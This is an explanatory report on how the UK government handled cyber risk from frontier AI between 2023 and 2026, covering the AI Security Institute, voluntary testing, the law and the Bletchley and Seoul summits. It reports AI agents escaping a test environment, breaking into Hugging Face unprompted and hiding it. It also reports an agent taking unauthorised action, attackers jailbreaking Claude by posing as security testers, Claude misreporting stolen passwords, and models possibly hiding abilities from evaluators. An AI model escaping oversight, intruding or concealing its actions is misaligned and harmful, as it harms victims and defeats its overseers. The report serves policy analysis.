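# How the United Kingdom has handled cyber risk from frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

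## How Britain oversees frontier AI and cyber security

Frontier AI is the British government's name for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models write software, and a model that does this well can also find and exploit faults in software. British governments have treated this as a national security matter since 2023. They have set up a public body to test the models, now called the AI Security Institute, but have passed no law specifically on frontier AI. Developers give the institute access voluntarily. The main question about British policy between 2023 and the end of 2026 is whether it still relies on voluntary access or has begun to impose legal duties when a model has dangerous hacking ability.

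*Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the UK government published in October 2023, gives the official definition of the term. It covers "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. It excludes powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Because the definition changes as the technology advances, the models it covered in 2023 would not qualify now. That is fine for a summit agenda but would be awkward in a statute, because a company has to know in advance whether a law applies to it.

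### Three different risks

"AI cyber risk" covers three things that people often run together, and British law treats them differently.

People who want to attack somebody else's computers can use AI for skill or labour. The House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) noted that AI can make it quicker and easier for anyone to stage an attack at scale.

Attackers can also target AI systems themselves. They may be able to turn a model against its owner by tampering with its training data or hiding instructions in a web page it will later read. Yogesh Agarwal, who runs the firm RightCue, was referring to this risk when he said, in SC Magazine UK's *How The UK’s Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*, that AI systems "create new attack surfaces". These attacks can affect systems other than frontier AI, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot.

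An AI agent can attack without anyone having asked it to. An agent is a model inside a program, called a scaffold, that prompts it to make a plan and carry it out step by step with tools such as a web browser. The UK government reported in 2023 that the agents of the time mostly got stuck in loops. Rough recounts that in the summer of 2026, agents running on an OpenAI model got out of their test environment during an internal evaluation and onto the open internet. There, without any human telling them to, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company, and tried to hide what they had done. This is a case of loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the oversight of the people responsible for it.

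### What would count as a legal trigger

A statutory cyber trigger is a legal condition about cyber capability or cyber harm that, once met, places enforceable duties on an AI developer. It consists of a condition, a duty, an enforcer and a penalty. If any of these is missing, the provision is either advice or a law about someone other than the developer.

Most of the difficulty is in defining the condition. Legislators could define it by capability, such as a model's success in taking over a simulated company network. That comes closest to the danger, but it requires someone to run tests, and tests miss some abilities. The UK government acknowledged in 2023 that users often find abilities that pre-release testing missed, and that a better scaffold or a little cheap extra training can add more after release. A model that fell below the threshold when tested could therefore cross it months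 later, even if its developer had built nothing new.

Computing power is much easier to measure. A developer can count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and can estimate the total before training starts. But it is a crude measure of hacking skill, and it becomes outdated as algorithms improve. The 2023 paper cited research suggesting that better algorithms roughly halved the computing power needed each year for vision and language models. If that rate held, performance that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about an eighth as many in 2026, or 1.25 × 10^25, so the newer model would fall well below a threshold of 10^26.

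The remaining option is to wait for an incident. An actual break-in shows that a model can do harm, but only after the harm has happened.

A developer's duty might be to test a model, to report, to secure the model against theft or to hold back its release. Enforcing any of these duties requires someone with the power to demand documents and impose fines. This is difficult for Britain because, as MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models, beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

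California and the European Union both use the computing power used to train a model as a stand-in for its ability to hack, and require the developer to assess the risk even if no one has shown that the model can hack. Under California's SB 53, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks, including a cyber attack by the model without human oversight, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can fine a provider that neglects the resulting duties. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers who sign it a way to show that they comply, and lists cyber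 offence among the risks they must assess.

### Who does what, and with what powers

The AI Security Institute opened in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, and its main job is to test new models before and after their release. It has more than 100 technical staff and advertises "priority access to top models" to recruits, but it has no right to that access. In a parliamentary answer of October 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Kanishka Narayan said the testing was done "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" and had covered over 30 models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also stated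 that the institute "is not a regulator".

Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that a peer asked in October 2025 whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister who leads on cyber security, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". On the government's reasoning, the financial regulator oversees how banks use AI, the data protection regulator oversees what happens to personal data, and nobody needs to regulate the model itself. This works tolerably well for a lender's credit-scoring tool but badly for hacking, where the user is a criminal whom no regulator supervises or where, as in the Hugging Face case, no user planned an attack.

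Another body, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is responsible for defence against cyber attacks. It is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The NCSC assesses threats, publishes guidance and helps the victims of serious attacks, but it cannot fine anyone or order a company to fix its systems. Sector regulators can demand information, inspect, issue enforcement notices and impose penalties, but only against companies in their own sectors. Ofgem shares responsibility for electricity and gas with the energy department, the Drinking Water Inspectorate covers water, and Ofcom covers parts of the internet's infrastructure. Building a capable model does not by itself place an AI developer in any of these sectors.

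This means that the body with expertise on frontier models has no powers, while the bodies that do have powers regulate sectors such as water or gas. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) similarly complains that, for AI in general, many regulators deal with some of the harms but no single body coordinates them, and that the law does not target the companies that create the systems.

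In the October 2026 speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) cited the factory inspectorate of 1833 as a precedent for the institute. It had four inspectors for thousands of mills, which Narayan took as proof that laws achieve little unless the state has the capability to enforce them. This is a fair point about expertise, but the inspectors had a statutory right to enter mills, and the institute has no equivalent right to examine models.

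### The reorganisation of July 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was responsible for both the institute and cyber security policy. Andy Burnham broke up the department after becoming Prime Minister in July. *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) sets out the transfer of the institute, AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. Narayan, previously a junior minister, became Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence on 20 July. He holds the post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and he attends Cabinet.

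Cyber policy went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026) reports that this separated AI security from the cyber brief for the first time, although Lloyd kept a government post and was expected to keep the cyber brief. Grace Carter, of the software company Elastic, told SC Magazine UK that being in the Cabinet Office could give the institute more direct influence across government. She also asked whether the institute and the NCSC, which depend on close collaboration, could stay coordinated when different parts of government set AI and cyber policy.

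If a new model looked able to disrupt a water company, for example, the institute, under the Cabinet Office, would test it. The NCSC, which answers to the Foreign Secretary through GCHQ, would judge who might use it. The culture department would be responsible for the policy on what the water company must do about it, and the Drinking Water Inspectorate would check that the company had done it. None of them could order the developer to do anything about the model's hacking ability.

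### The law already in force

The Computer Misuse Act 1990, the oldest of the relevant laws, punishes the attacker. It makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, with heavier sentences for people who do so to commit a further offence or who impair the computer. Using an AI model to hack does not change the offence. The Act also covers people who supply a hacking tool believing that it is likely to be used in an offence. It would be hard to apply this to the developer of a general-purpose model, which millions of people use for other things.

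The Act is poorly suited to attacks that an AI system launches unprompted. The basic offence requires a person who intends to gain access and knows it is unauthorised. Software cannot be tried, and an operator who never wanted the break-in lacks the required intent. The government said in 2026 that it intends to update the Act, but the plans that the law firm DLA Piper described do not address this problem. They cover new powers for the police and more room for security professionals to do their work.

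The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 place duties on the potential victims of cyber attacks. They cover operators of essential services above certain sizes in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. A water supplier, for example, is covered if it serves 200,000 people or more. Cloud computing services, search engines and online marketplaces are subject to a lighter version of the rules. An operator must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures and must tell its regulator within 72 hours of learning of an incident that significantly disrupts the service. The maximum penalty is £17 million.

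These Regulations are not a statutory cyber trigger in the sense used here, because the duty falls on operators such as hospitals and water companies rather than on AI developers. They do have all the other parts of a trigger: an incident as the condition, a duty to report it, a regulator and a fine. If an AI agent shut down a treatment works, the operator would have to report it, but the firm that trained the model would not. A developer is covered only if it also runs a listed service such as cloud computing, and then only for the security of that service.

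In January 2025 the government published the Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which gives developers thirteen principles for protecting AI systems from attack. They include training staff to recognise threats, securing the supply chain, and disposing safely of old models and data. A developer could follow all of them and still release a model that is very good at breaking into other people's networks. The code is also voluntary, so nobody enforces it and there is no penalty for ignoring it.

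The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, a power aimed mainly at illegal AI-generated content. Rough found in October 2026 that they had not yet made any such regulations.

### How a bill becomes law

A government normally needs an Act of Parliament to change any of this. The process begins, at least politically, with the King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads out at the opening of each parliamentary session. The speech lists the bills ministers intend to introduce, but it is not binding, and a listed bill may never reach Parliament.

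A bill goes through the same stages in the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and can start in either. First reading is a formality. Members debate the bill's principle at second reading, go through the text line by line in committee, and consider further changes at report stage. Third reading is the last debate on the whole bill. A bill that has not finished these stages when the session ends lapses unless Parliament agrees to carry it over. Parliament carried over the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would widen the 2018 Regulations, into the session that opened in May 2026.

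Members of either House can propose amendments to a bill, but most of those from outside the government fail. Government amendments, which ministers table, usually pass, so they are the quickest way to put something new into law when a suitable bill is already going through Parliament. On 19 October 2026 ministers tabled one on AI-related incidents to the cyber bill, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported. But an amendment must be relevant to the bill, which limits how much frontier AI law anyone can add to a bill about network security.

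If the second House changes a bill, the bill returns to the first, which can accept each change, reject it or propose a substitute. The bill then goes back and forth until both Houses agree on the same text, a process known as ping-pong. The unelected Lords usually give way. If they do not, the Commons can in most cases pass the bill without them after a delay of about a year. Royal Assent, now a formality, turns the bill into an Act.

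The cyber bill had not passed by 30 November 2026. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office still referred to passing it as a future step and promised another government amendment. Royal Assent will not bring all of the bill into force, because ministers must first consult on and write the detailed regulations, known as secondary legislation. SC Magazine UK reported in August that the law firm Pinsent Masons expected this work to extend towards 2029.

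## October 2023: cyber attack in the government's papers on frontier AI

In the last week of October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit, the British government set out how it expected AI to change hacking. It released three papers together: a discussion paper, a forecast to 2025 that drew on intelligence assessments, and a set of scenarios for 2030. The accompanying press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, listed cyber attacks by non-state groups among the summit's main subjects, along with biological weapons and loss of control.

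### The discussion paper

The main paper surveyed published research and had no fixed end date. In the paper, the UK government judged that frontier AI was likely to make existing cyber risks significantly worse, and described how attackers were already using models.

A novice could ask a model to explain an attack technique, criticise a plan or find information about a target. This help was limited in 2023 because models often made things up, but the government expected it to grow. Models mostly saved skilled attackers time. Models had helped them write viruses that keep changing to avoid detection, and users of underground forums claimed that ChatGPT let them quickly recreate malware (malicious software) in other programming languages. Criminals were also using AI for phishing (tricking people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file) and for imitating the voices of people the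 victim trusts. The government considered this a significant risk because most attackers get into an organisation by deceiving somebody.

It also listed malware that does nothing harmful until it detects its intended victim. It cited a conference demonstration from 2018, four years before ChatGPT, which is weak evidence about frontier AI.

The paper predicted that future attacks would be faster and larger, because software would do work that people had done, and that human defenders would struggle to keep up. It said that AI systems might eventually carry out their own attacks on the internet, but gave no date or probability. In its discussion of loss of control, it said that a system that escaped oversight could break into other computers to get money, computing power or access to critical infrastructure.

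The government thought models were highly likely to benefit defenders too, by spotting unusual network activity, scanning software for flaws and helping to catch malicious insiders. But it warned that defence might lag behind attack in the short term, since finding and repairing flaws automatically might need far more capable models than existed. It said the long-run balance between attack and defence was uncertain.

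Much of this depended on who could get hold of a capable model without working safeguards. Developers trained some models to refuse to help criminals, but users often got round the refusals with prompts known as "jailbreaks". Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were a harder problem because a user could cheaply retrain one to remove its safety features, the developer could not take it back, and the authorities would probably never notice private use.

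### The forecast to 2025

The second paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, is the easiest to check, because it has a deadline and uses the "probability yardstick" of British intelligence analysts. The yardstick gives each phrase a numerical range:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
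| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The government assessed that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking" by 2025. "Unlikely" meant a chance of between a quarter and about a third, so the assessment was less reassuring than it sounds. The deadline is slightly vague, because "by 2025" could mean the start or the end of the year. Elsewhere in the paper, the government refers to "the next 18 months", which would end in about April 2025.

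Even without fully automated attacks, the paper predicted that AI would make break-ins faster, more effective and more numerous by tailoring phishing messages and copying malware. It described experiments in using AI to find new flaws and evade detection as "significantly less mature". Overall, it said AI was more likely to amplify existing threats than to create new ones. Of all the risks it covered, it rated digital risks, including hacking and fraud, as the most likely and most damaging up to 2025.

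The government expected that AI would "almost certainly" let people with little skill carry out attacks that had been beyond them. It thought criminals were highly likely to adopt AI at about the same pace as everyone else, with a few moving earlier, and to use it for ransomware, in which the attacker locks a victim's files and demands payment. It thought they were less likely to create new kinds of malware with it by 2025. It made no separate forecast for hostile states and excluded military uses. On defence, it said only that generative AI would improve protection against digital threats, without estimating by how much.

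According to the paper, governments were highly likely to lack full insight into what private companies were developing, and regulation around the world was incomplete and highly likely to be failing to anticipate future developments. These findings raise doubts about a policy that lets companies decide what to show the state.

### The scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, consulted more than 50 experts before writing the third paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). The paper describes five scenarios for 2030 without assigning them probabilities. The Office assumed no new government action, so that policymakers could test their own ideas against each scenario, and left out any largely benign future. Both choices make the scenarios grimmer than a forecast would be.

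Cyber attack features heavily in two of the scenarios. In "Unpredictable advanced AI", open-source developers in the late 2020s combine several AI systems into highly capable agents, some of which hijack data and computing power to finish a task. Attacks on infrastructure and public services become much more frequent and severe, and incidents escalate between blocs of countries. In "AI 'Wild West'", models improve only moderately, but many suppliers offer them and many criminals use them. Thieves take trade secrets on a large scale, and cyber attacks and fraud start to overwhelm public bodies and companies.

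A law that applied only to models above some level of hacking ability might help in the first of these futures, if the authorities could reach open-source developers in other countries. According to the paper, that would probably be difficult. The law would do little in the second, where the harm comes from the number of users and no single model is especially dangerous.

The paper contains almost nothing about techniques such as phishing or how AI would help defenders. It does raise a problem for testing in a scenario called "Advanced AI on a knife edge", where evaluators cannot tell whether a system has recognised the test and is hiding its abilities.

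Officials promised a fuller version "shortly". The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)* (2024) is dated January 2024 but did not come out until April 2025.

### No threshold, and no rush to regulate

The UK government's discussion paper *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) concluded that the risks needed more research, and its original edition was subtitled "A discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk". The government stated on its web page for the paper that the paper "does not represent government policy", and put a similar notice at the top of the scenarios paper.

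None of the three papers proposed a threshold of hacking ability, computing power or damage at which a developer would have to act. The scenarios paper came closest, as its possible measures included requiring developers to report the training of large models and to carry out safety assessments, but the UK government recommended neither.

A threshold based on a model's hacking ability would have been hard to write in October 2023. The discussion paper described safety testing as ad hoc, without established standards or scientific grounding, so a regulator would have had no agreed test to apply. A duty to report large training runs would not have needed such a test.

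On 26 October, the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, said that the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He cited a general presumption in favour of innovation and argued that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The government would instead build its own capacity to test models. It had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in the speech.

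Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected to the second reason the same day. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he called it "overly bleak" and pointed to years of research into how AI works and how to reduce its social and ethical risks. On hacking, the government's papers support both sides. They explained quite well how AI helps phishers, but also said that nobody could reliably establish what a new model could do.

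A government's ignorance about frontier AI is a much better reason not to set a detailed safety standard than not to require companies to report or allow testing, since the government would learn from the reports and tests. Sunak wanted to test models without requiring companies to allow it, and relied on companies that had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models".

Sunak also acknowledged that developers had an incentive to compete on speed and should not be "marking their own homework". The discussion paper had made the same point in economic terms. Much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people other than its developer, who therefore has too little reason to prevent it, and a company that adopts strict standards alone may fall behind its rivals. The government accepted most of this standard argument for regulation but chose voluntary access.

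### The NCSC's forecast of January 2024

The next forecast, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, appeared on 24 January 2024 and covered the following two years. The NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks, mainly by improving methods attackers already used. The forecast was more specific than the October papers about who would gain. It graded the help AI would give attackers on a four-step scale, from lowest to highest: minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

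| Stage of an attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised criminals | Novice criminals, hackers-for-hire, activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing and other deception, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift |
| Malware and tools for exploiting flaws | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift |
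| Moving through a network after breaking in | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

Novices would gain most in phishing because they started from a low base and a model could write them a fluent message without the spelling mistakes that give many scams away. All three groups would get better at stealing data, since a model can pick out the valuable files in a large haul. The NCSC thought easier access to these capabilities would likely add to the ransomware threat.

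The NCSC expected more sophisticated uses of AI to remain limited to attackers with money, expertise and good training data. A model could produce malware that evaded current security filters only if it had been trained on high-quality examples, and the NCSC thought there was a realistic possibility (40–50%) that highly capable states had enough of them. It judged more advanced uses "unlikely" before 2025.

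The assessment covered states and organised crime, which the October forecast had not, and gave more attention to what happens after a break-in. It expected AI-assisted defence to offset some of the threat but said more research was needed to work out how much. It assumed no significant breakthrough towards AI that could transform society, and warned that such a breakthrough could change the outlook for malware and for attacks on unknown flaws.

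### The NCSC's forecast of May 2025

When the NCSC published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* on 7 May 2025, the main concern had moved from the use of AI to deceive people to its use to find flaws in software. The NCSC thought it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI-assisted vulnerability research, in which a model helps to find a weakness and write the code that exploits it. Sixteen months earlier, it had expected only limited gains in such research, mostly for attackers who were already capable.

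The NCSC was particularly worried about the period between a flaw being announced and everyone installing the fix. Attackers were already exploiting newly disclosed flaws within days, and AI would almost certainly shorten that time further. It was also highly likely that skilled groups able to adapt models or build their own would get better at finding "zero-days", flaws for which no fix exists.

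The NCSC had become more worried about defence. It saw only a remote chance, at most 5%, that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. It therefore considered a "digital divide" almost certain, with some systems keeping pace with the threat and a large proportion more exposed. It also saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not improve in time. It replaced the earlier assumption of no breakthrough with a warning that "technical surprise is likely".

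The NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks were "unlikely to 2027", and that skilled people would have to stay involved. The October 2023 paper had used the same word for the full automation of "computer hacking" by 2025, so the probability stayed at 25–35% while the date moved back by two years. The NCSC's forecast was also narrower, because it covered only advanced attacks that software carried out from beginning to end, whereas "computer hacking" includes very simple attacks.

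### How the forecasts fared

The government was right that full automation would not arrive by 2025, though an attack that year came fairly close. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and described it in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In a typical sequence, it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, and a human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. People also chose the targets and decided what data to take. The operators had to check Claude's findings because it sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not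 work.

Other parts of the early forecasts fit this case well. The discussion paper had warned about jailbreaks, and the hackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. They relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, which supports the view that AI would first improve existing methods. They were also a well-resourced state group, the kind of attacker the NCSC had said was best placed to use AI in advanced operations.

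In January 2024 the NCSC underestimated what such a group could do with a model. It forecast that AI would give even the most capable states minimal help with moving through a network after a break-in. Less than two years later, Anthropic found Claude trying stolen credentials on one internal system after another and working out what each credential gave access to. The NCSC had also treated high-quality training data as crucial, but these attackers used a commercial model that someone else had trained. By May 2025 the NCSC expected most groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

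The NCSC's forecast that skilled people would have to stay involved until 2027 also looks too cautious. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in summer 2026 had no human directing them. AISI, the AI Security Institute, also saw an agent take unauthorised real-world action during a cyber test, and called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". One could argue that neither case strictly counts, because the NCSC did not define an "advanced" attack and was writing about hostile groups. But its practical message was that any sophisticated attack would still need a skilled person, and the agents broke into Hugging Face without one.

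The analysts may still have had the odds right. They twice called full automation unlikely, with different deadlines. If each forecast gave it a 30% chance and the two were independent, the probability that at least one of the two events would happen was 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. The forecasts were not independent, but the calculation shows why one miss is weak evidence against the analysts. A 30% chance of something this serious is also high, which suggests that a government should have been preparing for full automation all along.

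The scenarios cannot be judged right or wrong in the same way, but the 2023 version placed the breakthrough in autonomous agents too late, in the late 2020s, and attributed it to open-source developers. Its June 2026 replacement, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), reported that AI systems already worked with high autonomy and outperformed experts in some fields. It cited measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the longest software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time. These went from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a leading commercial laboratory. A government can find such a company more easily than a scattered group of volunteers, though this one was American.

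The most confident forecast, that AI would increase the number and impact of attacks, is hard to check. Later in 2024, the NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated, cyber chief to warn* stated that criminals were using AI to increase the number and impact of attacks. But the wording closely follows the agency's January forecast, and a statement about how criminals use AI does not show how many attacks would have happened without it. Investigators usually cannot tell whether a well-written phishing email came from a person or a model.

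There is also no clear way to judge the forecasts about defence. The discussion paper called the balance between attack and defence uncertain, so no outcome could contradict it. The NCSC's warning about critical systems applied only if defences failed to keep up, and a 40–50% chance is compatible with either result.

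## Bletchley and Seoul: promises to test, without legal force

The Bletchley summit opened on 1 November 2023, six days after Sunak's speech, and produced two agreements. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement about the risks and benefits of AI. A smaller group of governments and ten AI companies then endorsed a statement on testing models. Neither created a duty in British law.

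### The Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) mentions cybersecurity once. The signatories wrote that they were "especially concerned" about the risks of frontier AI "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and that it might amplify other risks such as disinformation. They traced these risks to deliberate misuse and to models that do not act as people intend, which covers both criminals who hack with a model's help and AI agents that attack unprompted. But they did not describe the attacks they had in mind or say how capable a model would have to be to worry them, so no one could use the text as a threshold.

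The signatories mostly promised to cooperate. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks through international bodies, to support a research network and to keep talking. They also planned to build "respective risk-based policies", which meant that each country would write its own. Countries could classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and were to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. These terms were so loose that a government could claim to have kept to them whether it licensed every large model or only attended meetings. That looseness probably made it easier to get the United States and China to sign the same document.

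The signatories said developers had "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of unusually powerful systems, including by testing them. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but did not require it.

A roundtable on misuse, chaired by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, went a little further on hacking. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants concluded that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out attacks, including cyber attacks. They thought the risk would grow as models became more capable and more widely available, and that governments needed to add to the companies' own safeguards, especially through testing. Their wording about the models of the day was milder than the British forecast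 of the previous week, which looked ahead to 2025 and said AI would "almost certainly" put new attacks within reach of unskilled people.

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired another roundtable, on what developers should do. Its participants concluded that company safety policies "don't replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate". This was awkward for the government because the Prime Minister had just declined to rush into regulation. The government said it was publishing the roundtable summaries as chair of the summit and that they were not British policy.

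### The testing agreement

Ten countries, the EU and ten companies joined the testing agreement on 2 November. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the Declaration, but neither it nor any Chinese company joined the agreement.

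The published text, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker than its reputation. The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. They agreed that tests should take place before and after release and look for harmful capabilities, particularly those relevant to national security, but did not mention hacking. No company promised to hand over a particular model, and the participants did not settle how long before release testers would get a model or how much of it they could examine. The agreement sets out no consequences for a company that refuses testing or a model that does badly.

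Geography also limited the agreement's use to Britain. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders tested frontier models "developed within their countries", but only one of the ten companies, Google DeepMind, had its headquarters in Britain. The participants added that governments could still protect their citizens from models developed elsewhere. Britain therefore remained free to act, but the agreement gave it no right of access to an American company's unreleased model.

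Ministers described the agreement in stronger terms. In a UK Government press release that day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak called it a "historic agreement" to test models before and after release. A week later, in a written statement repeated in the Lords and published as UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the minister Paul Scully welcomed companies' commitments to work with the new institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing of their frontier AI models". The published agreement contains no such commitment. The companies may have promised more in conversation than in writing, but outsiders had no way to check.

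The same press release quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

### The institute's first mandate

Britain's contribution to the testing plan was the AI Safety Institute, which the government created by renaming and expanding the Frontier AI Taskforce. It remained part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Ian Hogarth continued as chair. The government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money.

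*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK Government's founding paper for the institute, gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute was to test advanced systems, research AI safety, and pass information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. The government listed "cyber-criminality" among the kinds of misuse that early tests would cover, along with chemical and biological science, persuasion and disinformation.

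The government made a good case for having a public tester. The companies that built the best models did most of the testing themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some national security tests also required secret knowledge that only governments had.

The institute had no authority over the companies. It "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one, and its evaluations were not pass/fail tests. The government acknowledged that the work would "depend on access to frontier AI systems". Leading companies had promised the taskforce priority access, but the government said only that it "will seek" the same for the institute.

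This design has some merit. A company may be more willing to show an unreleased model to scientists who cannot fine it or block its launch. The tests were also crude, and three months later the AI Safety Institute (2024) described them as preliminary and its own role as "a secondary check".

At that point the institute had about two dozen researchers and could not test every model. It chose which models to ask to test by estimating how likely each was to have harmful capabilities, based on the computing power used to train it and how widely available it would be. The EU and California came to use computing power for a different purpose, to decide which developers have legal duties.

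### The Seoul commitments

Companies promised more at the next summit, which Britain hosted jointly with South Korea in May 2024. The sixteen that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments included most of the large American developers, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the following summit, held in Paris in February 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

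Under the framework, a company assesses the risks of its models before release and, where appropriate, during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and explains how it will stay below them. It promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot stay below them.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that can take over a well-defended corporate network by itself. If tests show that a new model can do this, the company might train it to refuse hacking requests or offer it only to vetted customers. The company has promised not to release the model if it judges that the remaining risk is above the threshold.

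A statutory cyber trigger needs a condition, a duty, an enforcer and a penalty. The Seoul commitments resemble one, but their condition and duty are weak, and they have no enforcer or penalty.

Each company writes its own condition, which need not involve hacking. The signatories mentioned cybersecurity only as a way to protect their own unreleased models from theft. They agreed to take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including, where appropriate, their home governments, defined as those of the countries where they have their headquarters. Britain had organised the commitments, but it was not the home government of any of the sixteen signatories.

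The duty not to deploy is much stronger than anything the companies accepted at Bletchley. But each company decides whether its model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The signatories agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", without giving anyone the right to do so. They could withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit to society justified. They were still supposed to share more detail with trusted actors, "as appropriate".

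A company that broke its promise would face bad publicity but no legal penalty. California later introduced such a penalty in SB 53, which lets the attorney general seek a fine from a large developer that does not comply with its own published framework.

At Seoul, 27 nations made their own promise to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Ilott and Leung wrote in *Our First Year*, the institute's account of its work up to November 2024, that the negotiated text singled out chemical and biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight. They did not list hacking among these capabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that there was still no agreed set of thresholds by January 2026.

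Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist leading the international scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, welcomed the companies' promises but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Computer Weekly reported his comments in *AI Seoul Summit*. It also asked the technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

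### Did the laboratories give access?

The magazine had a reason to ask. The institute and the companies had been disagreeing about the Bletchley promise for months.

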